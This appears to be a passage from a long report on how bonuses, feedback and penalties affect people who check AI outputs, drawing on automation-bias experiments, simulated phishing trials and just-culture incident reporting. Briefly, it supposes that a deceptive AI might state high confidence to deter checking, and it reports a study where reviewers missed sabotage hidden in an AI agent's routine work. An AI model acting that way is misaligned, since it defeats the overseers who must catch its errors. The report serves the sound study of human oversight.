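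People who received bonuses and feedback still adopted more than half of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them. Across both groups, people were about as confident on questions where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right. People who are equally sure of their right and wrong answers won't know which ones to go back and report.

Shaw and Nave's experiment shows that people can become noticeably more careful without any threat. Shaw and Nave tested the bonuses and the feedback only together, so nobody can tell which of them helped, or whether either would have worked alone. Under the incentive models described earlier, losing $0.20 for a wrong answer should motivate people as much as gaining $0.20 for a right one, but they did not test this because they penalized no one. A larger penalty might also have had a larger effect, so the experiment does not show that punitive feedback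 is unnecessary.

The effect of feedback also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. When half the advice is wrong, feedback after each question constantly reminds people to be careful. Feedback on an AI that is rarely wrong could make them less careful, as it seems to have done in the searches for rare targets.

In the second study, Shaw and Nave also limited some people to 30 seconds a question. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, the share of correct answers on questions the chatbot got wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under the time limit. An employer who adds a bonus for accuracy but shortens the time for each draft could easily see no overall improvement in accuracy.

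### Paying people to think for themselves

A reviewer who checks everything wastes effort on outputs the AI got right. *When Thinking Pays Off* describes an experiment by Joshua Holstein and colleagues with a bonus meant to direct effort to where it was needed. The researchers showed 180 people distorted photographs of everyday things, each with an AI's label and its confidence in that label. People could accept each label or classify the image themselves. They had five minutes for up to 30 photographs, so classifying one themselves left less time for the others.

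One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer and another 3 if they had classified the image themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 for classifying the image themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups.

| | Same pay either way | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
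|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer labels directly. But with the bonus on every image, people often pressed the button for independent work and then entered the AI's answer. Some had presumably looked and agreed, but several said they did it for the money. A manager who looked only at acceptance rates would think this group had become far more independent, but its accuracy hadn't improved.

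With the targeted bonus, accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points on the images where human judgement was most useful. This makes the targeted bonus look better, but the evidence for the gain is weaker than it appears. Holstein and colleagues weighted people's results by their precision and report very small p-values. The gain was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which an ordinary comparison between two groups of 60 people could not distinguish from chance. The fall in direct acceptance was more than five times as large in standard deviations and is hard to doubt. People with the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and completed fewer images.

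Employers could copy this scheme only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well. The scheme would not help with mistakes the AI makes confidently, and a deceptive system might express high confidence in particular outputs to discourage reviewers from checking them.

What people hear about an AI can affect their effort even when their pay stays the same. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time spent less time and effort on each application than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. Dell'Acqua described this as falling asleep at the wheel.

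Collins doubts that making the recruiters more alert would have helped. By his reading of the results, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The more alert group, which had the worse AI, did about as well as that AI would have done alone. Recruiters with the better AI still overruled a lot of good advice and finished more than ten points below it. He also notes that the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their AI, so the wording may have influenced them as much as the AI's quality. The result on effort seems more secure than the one on accuracy. Either way, the results are a reason not to use effort as the measure of success, because these recruiters' extra effort did not go with a useful ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

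### Trained doctors and law students

Experiments with puzzles and distorted photographs do not show how trained professionals would respond. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

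Doctors who saw only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some faulty ones scored 73.3%. General training in AI hadn't made them immune to faulty advice, but it may still have helped. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, who might have scored even lower. The doctors also weren't told about their mistakes between cases, so it is unknown whether a correction after the first faulty recommendation would have protected them from the next.

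Law students did better at catching AI errors in long documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded. Someone still has to check that the suing company's paperwork meets the legal requirements, and each file is about 55 pages long. After 80 minutes of training, 66 students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement with supporting quotations from the file.

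Students with the AI judged about 5 percentage points more of the requirements correctly than students working alone, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted a few on requirements they would have got right alone. When judging whether a case had a defect serious enough to make it fail, students with the AI rejected 82% of bad cases, up from 73%, and accepted 91% of sound ones, up from 82%. Only 11 reviews involved such a defect, so the first increase is a single extra rejection, while the second is based on far more cases.

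Nobody paid these students for accuracy or told them each time they missed an error. They probably succeeded because a quotation with a page reference makes checking quick and so takes less effort, even with no change in rewards. When an AI answers without sources, the reviewer has to search all 55 pages.

The court's record suggests how much working conditions matter. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests for judgment, all of which the court had granted, and found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Court staff have about four minutes a case, and punishing them for the six misses would not have given them more time. The students had up to ten minutes a case and an explicit list of requirements to go through.

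There seem to be no comparable experiments on people reviewing AI-written code under different kinds of feedback, and none that compare a fine with an equal bonus for people checking any kind of AI advice.

### Errors that reviewers cannot recognise

Some reviewers have the time and motivation to check an answer and still can't tell whether it is right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers knew little about most of what they judged. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

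The model was right 75% of the time. After their research, the participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they could have done slightly better by accepting every answer without checking it. Research helped somewhat, because their confidence in the model's answer increased more when it was right than when it was wrong, but it increased in both cases. When people found nothing that contradicted the model, they often took this as evidence in its favour, even though they didn't know enough to recognise a contradiction.

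These people had already made the effort that a bonus or fine is supposed to produce, so a penalty for misses would probably just make them reject more answers, including good ones. Blame-free feedback would also be limited, because explaining why one answer about surgery was wrong teaches the reviewer about that operation but perhaps nothing that applies to the next one.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar limit with a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and more than 420 members of the public. On questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right, but by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

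They also compared the errors that people and the model made when working separately. The model was wrong on about 31% of the test questions, but most people were right on only some of these, which made up 8.9% of all questions. So even if people always knew when to overrule the model, their own answers would correct fewer than a third of its errors. Experts would presumably do better on the harder questions. These reviewers, though, could not correct the remaining errors under any system of rewards or penalties unless it also taught them something or got them to work much harder than they had.

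The ability to check AI outputs isn't completely fixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked, at Google DeepMind's request, whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round, and workers from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time in a later round, when they had more practice. Some of that increase may have come from weaker workers dropping out, since the researchers didn't assign people to practise or not. The increase is still a reason for employers to let reviewers learn before judging them careless or incapable.

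Workers' accuracy also depended on what they were shown. On sentences where a fact-checking AI had low confidence, Jain and colleagues showed some workers its search results and selected evidence. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but lowered it below that of unaided workers when the AI was wrong. In the later round, the evidence no longer helped the more practised workers, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An employer could therefore cause misses by showing reviewers an AI recommendation, and then blame the most experienced ones for following it.

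People detect some kinds of deception much better than others. Xu and colleagues included several sets of questions about spotting deceptive behaviour. On one, where the clues often looked like ordinary social manipulation, the majority's answer was right 83% of the time, slightly more often than the model's. On another, which included sabotage hidden in an AI agent's routine operations, the majority was right 42% of the time. People noticed signs that resembled everyday fraud and tended to overlook technical ones. The model's confidence did not predict its errors on any of these sets, so a targeted bonus like Holstein and colleagues' could not have directed reviewers to them.

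## Experiments with simulated phishing

A phishing email is meant to trick someone into clicking a malicious link, opening an infected file or typing a password into a fake website. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations to see who falls for them. Like a reliance drill, a simulated phishing test puts a deception into people's ordinary work, and the employer knows at once who missed it. Researchers have run large trials in which they randomly assigned how the employer responded to a failure. These trials are the closest available evidence on how people who check AI outputs might react to different kinds of feedback.

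One common response is embedded training. An employee who clicks on the link sees a web page that identifies the email as a test and points out the warning signs. If nothing else happens, this feedback is almost entirely blame-free, and several trials have compared it with no feedback.

### Training after a failed test

Embedded training helped only slightly at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees there through eight monthly tests in 2023. The fake emails used ten lures, such as a shared document or a traffic ticket. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error page. The hospital had assured employees that the results would not affect their employment.

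On average, employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The lure mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy.

More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and only 24% ended with the person confirming that they had finished. People who finished an interactive page, which asked them questions about an example email, were later about 19% less likely to fail than those who saw one and didn't finish it. But people who finish a voluntary quiz may be more careful to begin with. People who finished several static pages, which only gave advice, did worse with each one they finished. Ho and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier failures, but people who fail repeatedly may still differ from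 others in ways the data don't capture.

The figure of 1.7 points also understates how much the pages helped the people who saw them, because employees see embedded training only after they click on a lure. By the end of the first month 9.7% of staff had clicked, and the share rose steadily to 56% by the end of the eighth. In a typical month after the first, perhaps 30% of the people in the training groups had seen a training page. If they got the whole benefit, their failure rate was about 6 points lower than it would otherwise have been. This estimate is rough, but it is more relevant to an employer deciding how to respond to a particular person's miss.

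Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, measured that effect directly by sending two fake emails, two weeks apart, to about 11,000 employees of an American health company. Some of the people who fell for the first email immediately saw a page that explained their mistake and gave tips, and the others saw nothing. Of those who saw nothing, 50% fell for the second email too, compared with 40% of those who saw the page, so the feedback prevented about one repeat failure in five. With only one later email, the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasted. Bender and colleagues also can't say whether people had learned something or had come to fear punishment for another failure.

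In an earlier trial, embedded training backfired. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) reports a 15-month trial in which 14,733 employees of a large company were sent eight fake phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. Over the trial, that half entered a password or did something equally dangerous 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the half who got no training.

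Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought a security system had just stopped a real attack. The explanation is tentative, because only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it.

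Differences in timing may explain some of the disagreement. Bender and colleagues tested people again after two weeks and Ho and colleagues did so about once a month, but the emails in the 15-month trial came about two months apart on average. If feedback mainly reminds people that phishing exists, much of its benefit could disappear within two months. *Effect of Information Security Training and Services on Employees’ Compliance* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2018) describes a Korean workplace experiment in which training led employees to open less spam, but the effect lasted no longer than three months. Fading could explain why training failed to help in the 15-month trial, but not why it did harm.

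Training that doesn't follow a mistake may do even less. Ho and colleagues found no relationship between how recently employees had completed the hospital's compulsory annual security course and how often they failed. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company each received a single fake email. Most had already completed compulsory training, either videos alone or videos with interactive exercises. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained ones. But only 462 employees were untrained, too few to rule out a benefit as small as the one at the hospital. The trial tested instruction given in advance, so it has little bearing on what an employer should do after a miss.

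### Judging people by their failures

An employer that punishes failures has to decide how many warrant a penalty. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees failed at least one test in eight months, so a penalty for any failure would have reached most of the staff. The share who failed at least two was 26%, and 9.8% failed at least three. Hundreds of people fell for the eighth lure after avoiding the first seven.

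Punishing employees only after three failed tests would still catch many who were just unlucky. If every employee had been equally likely to fall for any given lure, about 5% or 6% would have failed three or more tests by chance, given the click rates that Ho and colleagues report. The real figure was higher, so some people seem to be more susceptible than others, but three failures are weak evidence that a particular person is one of them.

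The difficulty of the test matters too. Employees who received the email about the vacation policy were about 17 times as likely to click as those who received the one about Outlook. Rozema and Davis rated the difficulty of their lures on a scale from NIST, the US standards agency, and found that 7.0% of people clicked on easy ones and 15.0% on hard ones. An employer that punished clicks without accounting for difficulty would partly be punishing people for the email they happened to get. Similarly, a doctor tested mostly on planted omissions could be punished more than a colleague tested mostly on absurd doses, which are easier to spot.

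An employer therefore also can't judge a feedback regime by the failure rate over time. If the security team sends the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, failures will fall sharply however the employer treats the people who failed in January. Without a control group that receives the same lures, the employer could easily attribute the drop to a new penalty.

### Warnings copied to managers

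*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) compares embedded training with a mild penalty. The experiment involved 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, in jobs from logistics to accounting. Each received three fake emails over six weeks, at least two weeks apart. The emails linked to a website that asked for login details, and employees who entered any failed the test. The company also recorded clicks on the link, but these did not count as failures, because people sometimes open a site to decide whether it is genuine.

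Lain and colleagues combined three training conditions with three incentive conditions, making nine groups of about 500 people. After a failure, employees saw a training page immediately, received an email linking to the same page the next morning, or got no training. Within each training condition, some employees received warnings, some were promised a reward for reporting phishing, and the rest had neither.

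The morning after an employee failed a test, the company emailed them a warning that they had failed and would have to take a compulsory course if they failed again. After another failure, the company emailed them an instruction to complete the course within a week. It copied both emails to the employee's manager, who had to check that the employee took the course. This counts as punitive feedback, although nobody lost any pay or received a formal reprimand.

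The table covers the people who entered login details at least once, and leaves out the groups with rewards.

| Response to a failure | People | Clicked on all three lures | Entered login details at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 127 | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| Warning the next morning | 136 | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| Training page at once and warning the next morning | 143 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
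| Training email the next morning | 146 | 5.5% | 13.7% |
| Training email and warning the next morning | 135 | 8.2% | 20.0% |

People who received only warnings clicked on fewer lures than people who saw only the immediate training page, and the difference was statistically significant. Fewer people in the warnings group also made the more serious mistake of entering login details (15.5% compared with 21.9%), but this difference was not significant and could easily be due to chance. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment also can't rule out a real advantage of ten percentage points for the warnings.

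Both groups did better than the control group, but nobody told people in the control group that they had failed. An employee who gets a warning learns that the email was a test, that they fell for it, that their manager knows and that another failure will take up their time. Any of these could have made them more careful. The comparison with the control group therefore can't show that the threat worked, just as the trials of embedded training can't show that the advice on the page did.

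Lain and colleagues attribute the benefit to the reminder, because the training and the warnings both included one, but they acknowledge that they did not test a reminder by itself. Isolating the effect of punishment would require a group that received a private email about their mistake, with no copy to the manager and no mention of consequences.

The closest comparison to the warning is the training email sent the next morning, which opened with the same three sentences but then asked people to look at the training material and threatened nothing. Those who received it did about as well as those who received only warnings. Adding warnings to the training email brought no visible improvement. People who received both failed slightly more often, although chance could explain that. Warnings seemed to help only where the alternative was a page that appeared immediately. The benefit may therefore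 have come from sending a separate message the next day, which people are perhaps more likely to read than a page that interrupts them.

One weakness of this reading is that the training email put some pressure on employees. They were supposed to complete the training within seven days, and supervisors were responsible for seeing that they did. Even so, the results offer little evidence that copying in the manager makes people more careful than telling them privately.

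The compulsory course did not detectably help the people who had to take it. This is only weak evidence against the course, because only about 21 people in the group with warnings alone failed twice, and some of them had no lures left after that. Ho and colleagues mention another study, by William Gordon and colleagues, of an American healthcare organisation that required people who had failed at least five tests to take an intensive course. These people still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards, but they had also failed more often before the course, so it may have helped them without bringing them level with everyone else.

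### Chocolates and interviews

The reward in the 2024 experiment was a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. The reward made no detectable difference to how many emails people reported or how many they fell for. Among people who got no training, 25.6% of those promised chocolates failed at least one test, compared with 24.9% of the control group.

This is consistent with the incentive models' prediction that a bonus motivates as much as a fine of the same size, because the chocolates were worth little and few of the employees Lain and colleagues later interviewed knew about them. Almost all the interviewees said that such a reward wouldn't influence them, and one objected to rewarding people for doing the right thing. A reviewer might feel the same about a small prize for catching a planted error.

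Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 volunteers, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Nearly all of those who had failed remembered the training page, but almost none had read it. Several had no time, and others closed it as soon as they saw the email was a test. The few who read it said they already knew the advice, although they had fallen for every lure. One person described getting through a full inbox as "Next, next, next". These employees could list the usual signs of phishing but weren't looking for them when the email arrived.

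Most interviewees liked the tests and said the regular reminders kept them alert. But this company had run simulated phishing for years, and people who resented it may have been less likely to volunteer. Opinions on compulsory training were more divided. Some people wanted more tests, while others complained about yet another course on top of their work.

Some comments support having consequences for failing. One employee said they were certain both emails were bad but opened them anyway. Others thought that nearly all the phishing emails they got at work were tests, and that little would happen if they failed. If failing has no consequences and nobody seems to mind, some people will stop taking the tests seriously. Having a manager ask about a failure might be enough to prevent this, but none of the groups tested that.

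### Heavier penalties

Kim, Lee and Kim (2020), in *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats*, tested a much harsher response at one company. Bender and colleagues report that the company, a medium-sized manufacturer, sent a member of its security team to visit each punished employee. The employee temporarily lost access to the internal network, had to write a note explaining their behaviour, and was told that their annual performance review might suffer. Among employees who had fallen for a first fake email, punishment reduced the share who fell for a second by 25 percentage points compared with no punishment.

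The 25-point effect is two and a half times that of Bender and colleagues' feedback page, and it is the best evidence in this field that punishment can make people more vigilant. But the two experiments used different emails and staff, so their effects are not directly comparable. A visit from the security team is also a memorable way to learn about a mistake. If the unpunished employees got a less vivid explanation, or none, some of the effect came from the information rather than the penalty. A single later email can't show whether people stayed careful or whether the visits damaged trust in the security team.

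Employees who were punished for falling for the first simulated phishing email still fell for the second about twice as often as people who had avoided the first. Kim and colleagues also found that training reduced failures, and that people in higher positions were more likely to fall for phishing regardless of training or punishment. A company that enforced its penalties consistently would therefore have to punish many of its managers. If it spared them, junior staff would have reason to think the system unfair.

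The most direct comparison of blame-free and punitive feedback comes from a laboratory. Blythe, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulated Phishing And Employee Cybersecurity Behaviour (SPEC)*, studied three responses to falling for a fake email. Some participants saw a brief training message, some had to take a training course immediately, and some lost part of their performance pay. According to CREST, the British research centre that published the work, all three made people less susceptible to phishing than a control group. The side effects differed:

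| Response | Susceptibility to phishing | Perceived fairness | Anxiety and mental workload | Performance on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief message | Lower | No harm found | No harm found | No harm found |
| Compulsory course | Lower | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Lost pay | Lower | Worse | Worse | No harm reported |

CREST recommends the brief message because it reduced susceptibility without these side effects. This is reasonable for an employer whose staff make the occasional slip. But CREST's summary does not rank the three responses by how well they worked, and they could differ a lot even though all three beat the control group. The size of the difference matters to an employer guarding against a disastrous error, who might accept some anxiety in return for a much lower failure rate.

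Compulsory training also made people worse at their other tasks, which lost pay did not. Participants considered both unfair, although employers often regard retraining as the kind alternative to punishment. An interruption during timed work may well feel like a penalty. CREST describes the loss of productivity as short-term, and holding the training at a quieter time might avoid it.

A laboratory also can't reproduce some of the ways people avoid punishment at work. *To Reward, or Not to Reward*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes surveys of organisations that used punishments to encourage reporting. Most users said they had changed how they used email. Many avoided opening emails at certain times of day or waited for people to resend a request, and some forwarded work emails to unapproved personal devices.

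The article doesn't include a comparison with organisations that didn't punish employees, so it can't show how much of this behaviour the punishments caused. But the behaviour makes sense for someone trying not to fail a test, and it would improve the employer's figures. For example, an employee who opens no emails on Mondays can't click on a simulated phishing link sent that day. Someone reviewing AI outputs might similarly leave difficult drafts for a colleague, or secretly paste them into another AI tool for a second opinion.

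### Reporting suspicious emails

Clicks show whether people fell for a deception, but employers also want people to report attacks, since one early report can protect everyone else. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 17 lures drew both clicks and reports, and for 9 of them the first report came before the first click. Similarly, a doctor who reports a wrong draft could warn colleagues who use the same AI. Reporting can mean flagging a suspicious email or admitting to having fallen for one, and a penalty could easily affect the two differently.

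Positive feedback seems to encourage reporting. Bender and colleagues sent a message to some of the people who had neither fallen for the first fake email nor reported it. The message congratulated them on avoiding the trap and explained why reporting matters. Of those who received it, 10% reported the second email, compared with 7% of similar people who did not, and slightly fewer fell for it (20% compared with 22%). Among people who had fallen for the first email, reporting rose from 15% to 19% with feedback on the mistake, but this increase could be due to chance.

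During the 15-month trial, employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails and kept using it throughout, with no sign of fatigue. About 68% of the reports were correct. Some employees got confirmation when they correctly reported a malicious email, while others heard back only when they had reported a harmless one. Those who got confirmation reported more emails. However, Lain and colleagues counted people in the first group only if they had made at least one correct report. People who report more emails are more likely to get at least one right, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the feedback.

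*Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification* (Jensen, Wright and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments in a simulated workplace, where participants reported phishing through a system with game-like features. Different versions told people whether their reports were correct, attached names to the reports, added rewards or punishments, or displayed the results publicly. Public results with both rewards and punishments gave the best balance between encouraging reports and keeping them accurate. This seems at first to support punishment.

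But the punishments were for incorrect reports. *Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification* likens the punishment-only version to a public "wall of shame". People in that version were penalised for reporting a harmless email and gained nothing for catching a phishing email. In reviewing terms, the successful combination rewarded hits and penalised false alarms. Its success fits the threshold model, but it is not evidence for punishing reviewers who miss errors. Jensen and colleagues also warn that displaying incentives publicly may increase false alarms, perhaps because it changes why people report. Another limitation is that participants in a simulated workplace don't have to keep working with the same colleagues afterwards.

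There is much less evidence on admitting mistakes. In the 15-month trial, 6% of the people who did something dangerous and saw no training page telling them so immediately reported the email. The report form had a box to say they had opened the link or attachment, and 96.3% of those who reported the email ticked it. Employees who recognised their mistake and reported the email were thus nearly always honest about it, at least when that took only one tick.

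Nobody knows how many of the other 94% realised what had happened and kept quiet. Most probably never noticed, since a fake login page can look as if it has failed to load. Employers face the same uncertainty about reviewers' unreported misses. Fear of sanctions could reduce that 6%, but it could also make people look back more anxiously at what they had clicked on. Lain and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the largest with a penalty, had the groups needed to test whether employees became less willing to come forward, but they analysed reporting only for the reward and not for the warnings.

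### Why AI review may differ

Dealing with email is incidental to most jobs. A nurse who opens a message about the vacation policy is thinking about her vacation, not security. The interviews suggest that many people fail because they aren't looking for deception, even though they know what it looks like. If so, a brief reminder is about as useful as a lesson. Checking outputs, by contrast, is the reviewer's task, and a doctor reading an AI draft already knows that it may be wrong.

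The phishing results therefore apply best to reviewers who approve drafts without opening the record. These reviewers also fail through inattention, and a short private message after a miss might help them as much as a warning copied to a manager. For reviewers who look carefully and still miss errors, explanations are probably more useful than the phishing trials suggest. Employees ignored the training pages partly because they had other work to do and already knew the advice. A doctor may not already know which line in the record contradicted the draft, and reading the explanation need not compete with other work if the hospital counts it as part of the job.

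The frequency of feedback may matter as much as its content. The phishing tests came every two weeks to two months, and the evidence for a benefit is stronger at the shorter intervals. In the drill Hunter and colleagues propose, a doctor would see a planted error about once a month. If the doctor caught 60% of them, feedback on misses alone would come about five times a year, and the effect of each reminder would probably fade before the next. The hospital could plant more errors or also tell doctors about the ones they caught, much as Bender and colleagues wrote to people who had avoided the lure.

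Phishing tests also understate the harm that excessive caution would do in reviewing AI outputs. Someone can pass every test by ignoring any email with a link in it. The trials of training and warnings did not count the genuine messages that people ignored, so the improvements might reflect a better ability to recognize phishing or just a lower threshold for suspicion. An employee who ignores a real message about the vacation policy loses little, and the sender will probably write again. But a doctor who checks drafted replies to patients has to deal with every draft, and rewriting good ones in response to a penalty keeps patients waiting.

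Penalties may also matter more to reviewers than to employees taking phishing tests. An accountant who fails a phishing test may be embarrassed by a note to their manager, but the failure is little evidence of how well they do accounting. A reviewer's job is to catch errors, so a record of misses is evidence that they do it poorly. Reviewers may try harder to avoid such a record than the Swiss employees tried to avoid a compulsory course, and they have more to lose by admitting to a miss that nobody has found.

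## Incident reporting where honest mistakes go unpunished

In a phishing test, the security team already knows who clicked, so these tests reveal little about whether people report their own mistakes. Airlines and hospitals rely on staff to report errors that managers would otherwise never hear about, and some have promised not to punish staff who report them. Their records are the best evidence available on whether people disclose mistakes. But the records are mostly counts of reports, which can rise because people have become more honest or because they have made more mistakes.

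### From no blame to just culture

During the 1990s many safety specialists called for a "no-blame culture", because punishing people for unintended slips does little to prevent more of them. In the foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of aviation organisations called GAIN, the psychologist James Reason wrote that this was better than punishing everyone but had two weaknesses. He thought a no-blame policy does not deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly do dangerous things, and gives managers no way to distinguish them from people who make honest mistakes. Reason's alternative was a just culture, in which staff trust the organisation enough to report their mistakes but also know what behaviour it will punish. He thought that aviation organisations judged only about 10% of the acts that contribute to bad events to be culpable, though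 he gave this as a general impression, not a study result.

David Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, a guide for hospital executives, compared three ways of deciding whom to discipline. One is to go by the outcome. A Texas hospital gave nurses points for each medication error, including 5 if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose their job. Marx calculated that a drunk nurse whose patient was lucky might score under 20, while a conscientious nurse whose patient died could score over 80.

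Other employers punish anyone who knowingly breaks a rule. But in more than half of the maintenance mishaps at one US airline, someone had knowingly violated company policy, and most of these violations had become normal practice. Marx gives the example of a hospital worker who takes a blood sample from a patient annoyed by the bright lights. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but she labels them at the nurses' station so that the lights can go off sooner, and she puts this patient's name on someone else's blood. If she expected punishment, she might say she had followed the rule, and the hospital would never learn how the mix-up happened.

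Marx prefers to base discipline on whether someone consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This excludes negligence, where someone fails to see a risk they should have seen, although most company policies at the time punished that too. The argument for excluding it is that threats can't deter people who don't realise they are doing anything dangerous. The American Law Institute, whose model penal code Marx quotes, replied that the prospect of punishment gives people a reason to take care beforehand. Both arguments apply to people checking AI outputs, because a doctor doesn't choose to miss a wrong dose but does choose whether to open the patient's record. Marx favours protecting the negligent because their reports are very useful. He credits this approach with large reductions in accidents in other industries but gives no figures.

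He later simplified the scheme. In a 2007 interview with AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, he described three kinds of behaviour: human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. The responses in the table come from a summary of his work on the course website Sophia, and the examples are invented.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Response | Example in AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | A slip that nobody chose | Console the person and improve the system | Reading the record but confusing two similar drug names |
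| At-risk behaviour | A shortcut that seems safe or justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut | No longer opening the record because the AI is nearly always right |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious, unjustifiable risk | Sanction | Approving a whole afternoon's drafts unread to go home early |

European aviation law makes a similar distinction. It protects people whose actions fit their training and experience, but not those who commit gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts, according to *Just culture*, a page from Finland's transport regulator, Traficom. Software companies apply some of the same ideas in blameless reviews of outages.

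Many AI reviewers who have stopped checking probably belong in the middle row. Each time they approve an output without reading it and it turns out fine, skipping the check seems safer, and with a reliable AI almost all of these outputs turn out fine.

### A quota of 200 items an hour

Suppose an insurer's AI summarises claims, and a reviewer approves a summary that states the wrong policy limit. The written procedure requires reviewers to open the policy every time, which takes about 45 seconds. A reviewer who followed it would finish about 80 items an hour, but the quota is 200.

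Reason's decision tree, which GAIN reproduces, starts with intent. The reviewer meant to click "approve" but not to let an error through, so this wasn't sabotage. They were also sober. But they knowingly skipped a step, so the manager has to ask whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. It was not workable at 18 seconds an item, so this was a "system-induced violation", and the insurer should change the quota or the procedure. If the quota had allowed a minute an item, the same shortcut would have been a possible reckless violation.

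If the reviewer did open the policy but misread it, the manager applies the substitution test, asking whether an equally competent and motivated colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the error is blameless, though the reviewer may need training or counselling if they have made similar errors before. If not, the manager looks for poor training, poor selection or inexperience, and considers negligence only if none of these explains the error.

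Under Marx's three categories, skipping the policy was at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching. But coaching someone to open every policy is pointless while the quota makes that impossible. A more detailed chart by another psychologist, Patrick Hudson, also assigns duties to managers and supervisors. When staff can't follow a procedure and still get the work done, managers have to find out how the procedure came to be approved, and workers have to report the problem. A reviewer who had never complained about the quota would have neglected that duty, unless complaining was risky.

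Small details can change the verdict. If the reviewer had written a script that approved everything while they were at lunch, most people would call that reckless even if every summary was correct. Marx describes a blood-bank technologist who forged a colleague's initials on a safety check to avoid speaking to a supervisor she disliked. He classes her conduct as reckless even though the blood was the right one. A reviewer who ticks a box marked "policy checked" without opening the policy has also made a false record. But if the software won't release an item until someone ticks the box, and all forty reviewers do this to meet the quota, it would be hard to defend punishing only the one whose error was discovered.

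The wording of the substitution test matters a great deal for errors that reviewers catch only some of the time. Suppose every reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a wrong policy limit. Almost any miss would pass if the question is whether a colleague *could* have missed the error. If the question is whether a colleague *would* have missed it, the answer is probably no, so a reviewer who was merely unlucky would fail. GAIN includes both versions. It seems fairer to apply the test to how the reviewer worked than to the miss itself. If most colleagues also open about one policy in ten, according to the software's logs, the reviewer worked the same way they did.

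### Limited immunity for American pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A few weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding, but the warning hadn't reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA receives the reports.

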